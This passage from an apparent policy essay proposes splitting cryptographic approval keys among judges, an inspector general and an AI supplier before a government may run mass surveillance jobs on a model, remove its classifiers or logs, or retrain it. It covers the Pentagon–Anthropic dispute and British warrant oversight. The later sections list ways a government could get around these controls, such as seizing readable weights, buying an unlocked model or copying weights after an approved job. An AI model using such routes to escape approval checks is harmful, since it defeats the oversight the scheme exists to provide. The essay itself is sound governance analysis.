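| Analysing more than 20 citizens in one job | 3 of 5 holders | Two working days | Start with 20 people, then wait for approval |
| Removing a classifier, log or other safeguard | 3 of 5 holders | One week | Remove the classifier for 72 hours but keep the log |
| Retraining the model | 4 of 5 holders | Two to four weeks, including new tests of refusals | Keep using the old version |

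Britain's urgent procedure would not suit the first action. A phone tap may produce little in three working days, but a model could finish all the protest profiles in an afternoon, before any judge looked at the request. An emergency rule for AI should therefore limit the number of people it covers as well as the time before a judge's review.

To approve a job, each holder would sign a hash of the job description, and the attested software would run the job only with enough valid signatures. The holders would also need access to the usage log and records of where the data came from, to check that the agency had described the job honestly. IPCO's inspections already cover AI tools that analyse intercepted data, but commissioners do not approve each use of a model.

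Judges are probably the best holders of key shares, since federal judges in the United States have life tenure and the surveillance court already handles secret applications. An inspector general knows the agency better, but the president can remove one. Congressional intelligence committees are independent of the president when the other party controls them. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot veto an executive decision by itself, so giving committees a share might be unconstitutional. They could instead receive a copy of every request and decision.

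The supplier understands the model's safeguards best and could usefully judge a request to retrain the model. But the supplier knows much less about whether an investigation is lawful, and the government has many ways to pressure it.

Suppose three judges, an inspector general and the supplier each hold one share. A president who controlled the inspector general and the supplier would need only one judge, and would have a 48.8 percent chance of getting one under the assumptions above. If the software also required signatures from at least two judges, the chance would fall to 10.4 percent.

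### The disputed phone call to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the military might react to a supplier that has a share in approving its use of AI. Emil Michael recalled that, under the terms discussed in December 2025, the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a limit. The Pentagon described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Anthropic denies that it sought such a role.

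The two sides may have understood the same conversation differently. Anthropic could have meant the call as a way to loosen a limit that proved too strict, but to a commander it would mean asking a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been a weak safeguard as well as an unwelcome one. Anthropic would have been the only outside party deciding, relying only on the caller's description, and the department could have acted without calling.

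In a 3-of-5 scheme, the supplier could not approve or block a job alone. The other holders could approve a lawful operation even if the supplier objected or did not respond. The government might still describe the supplier's share as interference, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling would support that claim. A law assigning the shares would protect the supplier better than a contract would. The supplier could also hold a share only for decisions about retraining and safeguards, which would keep it out of individual operations.

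### How a government could get the approvals

Ordering the supplier to cooperate would give the government one of the five key shares. But as with attested logging, the government could avoid the other holders by demanding the supplier's readable copy of the weights or buying an unlocked model from another company.

An agency could also try to keep the model's weights after an approved job. If three key holders released the weights to an ordinary server for one lawful job, an administrator could copy them and never need approval again. To prevent this, the weights have to stay inside attested hardware that checks for signatures before each job that requires approval.

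Secrecy lets the agency hide facts from the holders, as MI5 did, and the law can stop the holders from telling the public what they refused. Britain reduces the second problem by publishing the number of refusals each year, although the figures do not show what the agencies had wanted to do.

A government can also weaken the holders through their budget. The Home Secretary, who approves MI5's warrants, also allocates money to the office that reviews them, IPCO. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and their commitment from 90 days a year to 80, which reduced their total time by 23 percent. IPCO says this did not affect its service for authorisations. But the commissioners now have 1,040 working days a year between them, and reviewing 6,543 warrants in that time would mean about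 six a day for each commissioner at work, on top of any other duties.

The rules can change quickly too. During the pandemic, the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* extended the deadline for reviewing an urgent warrant from three working days to nine. The government made the regulations on March 26, 2020, and they took effect the next day. The Commissioner had said the change was needed, and it expired after 12 months, but a hostile government could use an emergency as a pretext to loosen the rules.

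Lowering a cryptographic threshold from three holders to two is harder to do secretly, because three of the existing holders would have to help create new shares. But the government could wait for the next model and have that model's key split among five people it chooses.
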